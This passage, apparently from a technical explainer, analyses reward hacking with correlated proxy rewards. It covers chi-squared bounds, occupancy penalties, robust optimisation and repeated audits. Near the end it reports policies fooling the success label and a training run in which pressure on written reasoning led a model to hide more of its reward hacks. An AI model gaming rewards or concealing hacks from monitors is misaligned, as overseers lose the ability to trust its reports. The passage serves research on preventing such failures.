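The bound guarantees that the first policy improves on human driving, but it gives no guarantee for the second. A policy that exceeds the limit may still improve on human driving, but the correlation is too weak to rule out that it does worse.

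### Applying the bound to the airline agent

The same algebra applies to whole rollouts, with the success label as the true reward. In the first airline audit, the correct cancellation had a phi of 0.71 and appeared in 62% of rollouts. If training raises that share to 100%, $g$ is 0.78 and the limit on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 1.11. If nothing else about the rollouts changes, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ equals $g$, which is well below the limit. The success rate then rises from 60% to 87%, the rate already observed among rollouts with a correct cancellation.

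In practice, other things will change too, and $\chi^2$ includes all of them. Suppose training also changes the wording of ten messages independently, each with a $\chi^2$ of 0.1. The factors $1 + \chi^2$ multiply over a rollout, so the wording alone gives 1.1¹⁰ − 1 = 1.59. The square root is 1.26, which is already over the limit, even though the new wording may be harmless.

Over long conversations, the bound is therefore too conservative to certify most updates. Laidlaw and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, instead of comparing entire rollouts. But a designer who wants a guarantee for an agent like this one would probably get only a rough warning that the old correlation becomes less reliable the more the agent's behaviour has changed for a given gain in the proxy.

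### What the bound assumes

Above all, the bound assumes that the new policy does nothing the old one never did. If no human driver had ever stopped on the ramp, the old share would be zero, and dividing by it would make $\chi^2$ infinite. The old rollouts would contain no information about whether stopping was harmless or disastrous.

A language model technically satisfies this assumption because it gives almost every possible text some probability, but that helps little. If the new policy always gives a reply that the old one gave once in a million attempts, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 1,000. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would have to rise by 436 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed an improvement.

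The bound also assumes that $r$ is known. A designer has only an estimate from a sample, and rare behaviours that the sample missed can make the estimate too high, as with the 100 merges. The environment must stay the same too, so a correlation from conversations with one simulated customer might not hold for another. The guarantee applies to whatever the designer used as the true reward, so if that was an imperfect success label, the bound guarantees improvement only on that label.

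### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

The bound suggests subtracting a penalty for moving away from the old policy while training on the proxy:

$$\text{maximise}\quad J_{\text{proxy}} - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

Here $J_{\text{proxy}}$ is the average proxy reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation under the old policy. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty, so the multiplier on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ falls from 0.87$\sigma$ at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.44$\sigma$ at 0.9.

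The KL penalty common in language-model training has a similar purpose but penalises rare behaviour less. If a reply's probability rises from one in a hundred to certainty, the KL divergence is 4.6 and $\chi^2$ is 99. If it rises from one in a million, the KL divergence only triples, to 13.8, but $\chi^2$ increases to about a million.

Standard KL penalties also compare the two policies' actions in each situation, which can miss differences that build up over time. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in the situations the policy reaches as well as in its actions. They prove that no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

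Their experiments support this. The table compares $\chi^2$ penalties of both kinds:

| Setting | Base policy | Penalty on choices | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

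Both penalties prevented the collapse seen with the unrestricted proxy, but only the second clearly improved the pandemic and glucose policies.

For a language model that writes a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same. They can differ for an agent that uses tools or talks to a customer, because small changes in what it does can lead to very different situations. In the single-reply setting, training with the $\chi^2$ penalty reached a true reward of 16.94 and training with the KL penalty reached 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. The difference between the $\chi^2$ and KL results is smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

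These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that easily would have little need for a proxy. Some versions were also unstable. With a KL penalty on situations alone, the median traffic score was −1.34 thousand, but the standard deviation over five runs was 22.6 thousand, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

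Staying close to the old policy also limits what the new one can learn. The penalised pandemic policy closed only 11% of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward. If success requires a step that the old policy never takes, as in the star-graph puzzle, a strict penalty would prevent the new policy from finding it.

### Training against the worst plausible goal

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy, so the method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

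To see how this works, split the rescaled true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part that doesn't:

$$Z = r\tilde Z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;W$$

$W$ is everything about the goal that the proxy fails to capture. Under the old policy it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, $W$ is low wherever the new policy has increased its visits for reasons other than raising the proxy. The improvement in true reward is then

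$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

This is positive under exactly the same condition as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, so it doesn't extend the guarantee to more policies, but it does give a more accurate figure. For the policy that always stops on the ramp, the earlier bound allows a loss of up to 10.1 standard deviations, while the new formula gives the actual loss, 6.7. The match is exact because, with only three behaviours, $W$ can take just two forms. The new formula also no longer penalises the part of the change in behaviour that raises the proxy.

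Liu and colleagues tested the method in the same five environments. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method and earned broadly similar true rewards. The better worst-case scores are expected, because the method optimises them. In a fairer test, they evaluated the traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 randomly chosen true rewards at each of several levels of correlation. The new method had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

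A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time, acceleration and the distance between cars. The designer can then see from the worst-case weights which feature the policy is neglecting. This version did better when the list of features was right, but its performance dropped when the true reward included features missing from the list.

The experiments also show how hard it is to keep a policy within familiar behaviour. Both methods use a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy reaches each situation than the base policy does. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained this network too little, and that their policies still did things the base policy never did. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced this. But the worst-case scores leave out rollouts with unseen behaviour, where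 the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, so they understate the risk for any policy that still produces such rollouts.

The method also needs a value for $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best value. A designer with success labels could set $r$ below the measured correlation to allow for sampling error.

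### What measuring again can repair

Repeating the audit after each round of training can catch a proxy that is starting to fail. In the ramp example, suppose the policy gradually stops more often and splits its other attempts equally between smooth and clumsy merges. The correlation between speed and short commutes reaches zero once the policy stops in 5.6% of attempts. By then, the average commute has risen only from 11.1 to 11.5 minutes. A designer who measures again at that point can remove the speed reward before it does much damage. If the policy stopped in 30% of attempts, the correlation would be strongly negative.

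Repeating the audit works only if the policy changes little between audits. Pan and colleagues found jumps where somewhat larger networks behaved completely differently, so this condition may not hold. A designer who replaces the model with a more capable one should repeat the audit early in the new training run.

Measuring the correlation again also doesn't show how to fix the reward. If the new correlation is negative, recalibrating the weight to match it would penalise speed. The policy would then learn to merge clumsily at 50 km/h. The average commute would be 12 minutes, which is still worse than with human driving. The original reward failed because speed doesn't distinguish a smooth merge from a blocked ramp, and changing the weight on speed can't correct that. The designer needs a different component, such as a penalty for stopping or a direct measure of commute time.

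Changing the reward weights doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. If the policy now stops on the ramp every time, its rollouts contain no merges to reinforce, and a new component would give every attempt in a group the same score. The simplest fix is often to return to a checkpoint saved before the problem began.

A component's correlation with success can also be misleading. It may fall only because the component no longer varies, as happened with the correct cancellation, or stay high while the policy gets worse, as in some of Pan and colleagues' simulators. The over-weighted mathematics reward likewise stayed positively correlated with success while accuracy fell. Each new audit should therefore start by comparing the success rate with the previous round's on the same tasks. If it has dropped, the designer should investigate even if every component still correlates well with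 success.

Success labels can take a lot of work to collect, and measuring changes in a policy's behaviour may help a designer decide which rollouts to label first. However, such measures are too unreliable to replace the labels. Pan and colleagues tried to detect trouble by comparing each policy's choices with those of a trusted policy. They tested several distance measures on five sets of traffic and COVID policies. The measure that worked best on the COVID policies had an AUC of 0.88 there but only 0.57 on one of the traffic sets, and every measure fell below 0.60 on at least one set.

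### When the success label is being gamed

Repeated audits fail if the policy learns to fool the success label. In the tomato gridworld, for example, the robot can stand in a sprinkler from which all the plants appear to be watered, and the proxy rewards it for doing so. The researchers could see the harm because the simulator also records which plants are really watered. If the success label came from the robot's own view, standing in the sprinkler would count as a perfect result. The audit would then record more successes as the robot stood there more often, and the designer might raise the reward.

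The language-model experiment had a milder form of this problem. Its "true" reward was a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy could also hack with enough optimisation. They therefore did not train a policy on it, but it was good enough for evaluating policies trained on something else.

A similar problem affects developers who read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty reached the model's reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, so a designer who counted admissions would have seen a large improvement. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the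 share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less often.

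Recalculating from the gamed label cannot detect this kind of failure. As with the rubric rewards, the designer needs independent evidence, such as direct inspection of the final database or a second verifier. But if the designer keeps changing the reward until the policy's outputs also pass the second verifier, the policy will gradually adapt to that verifier's mistakes too.
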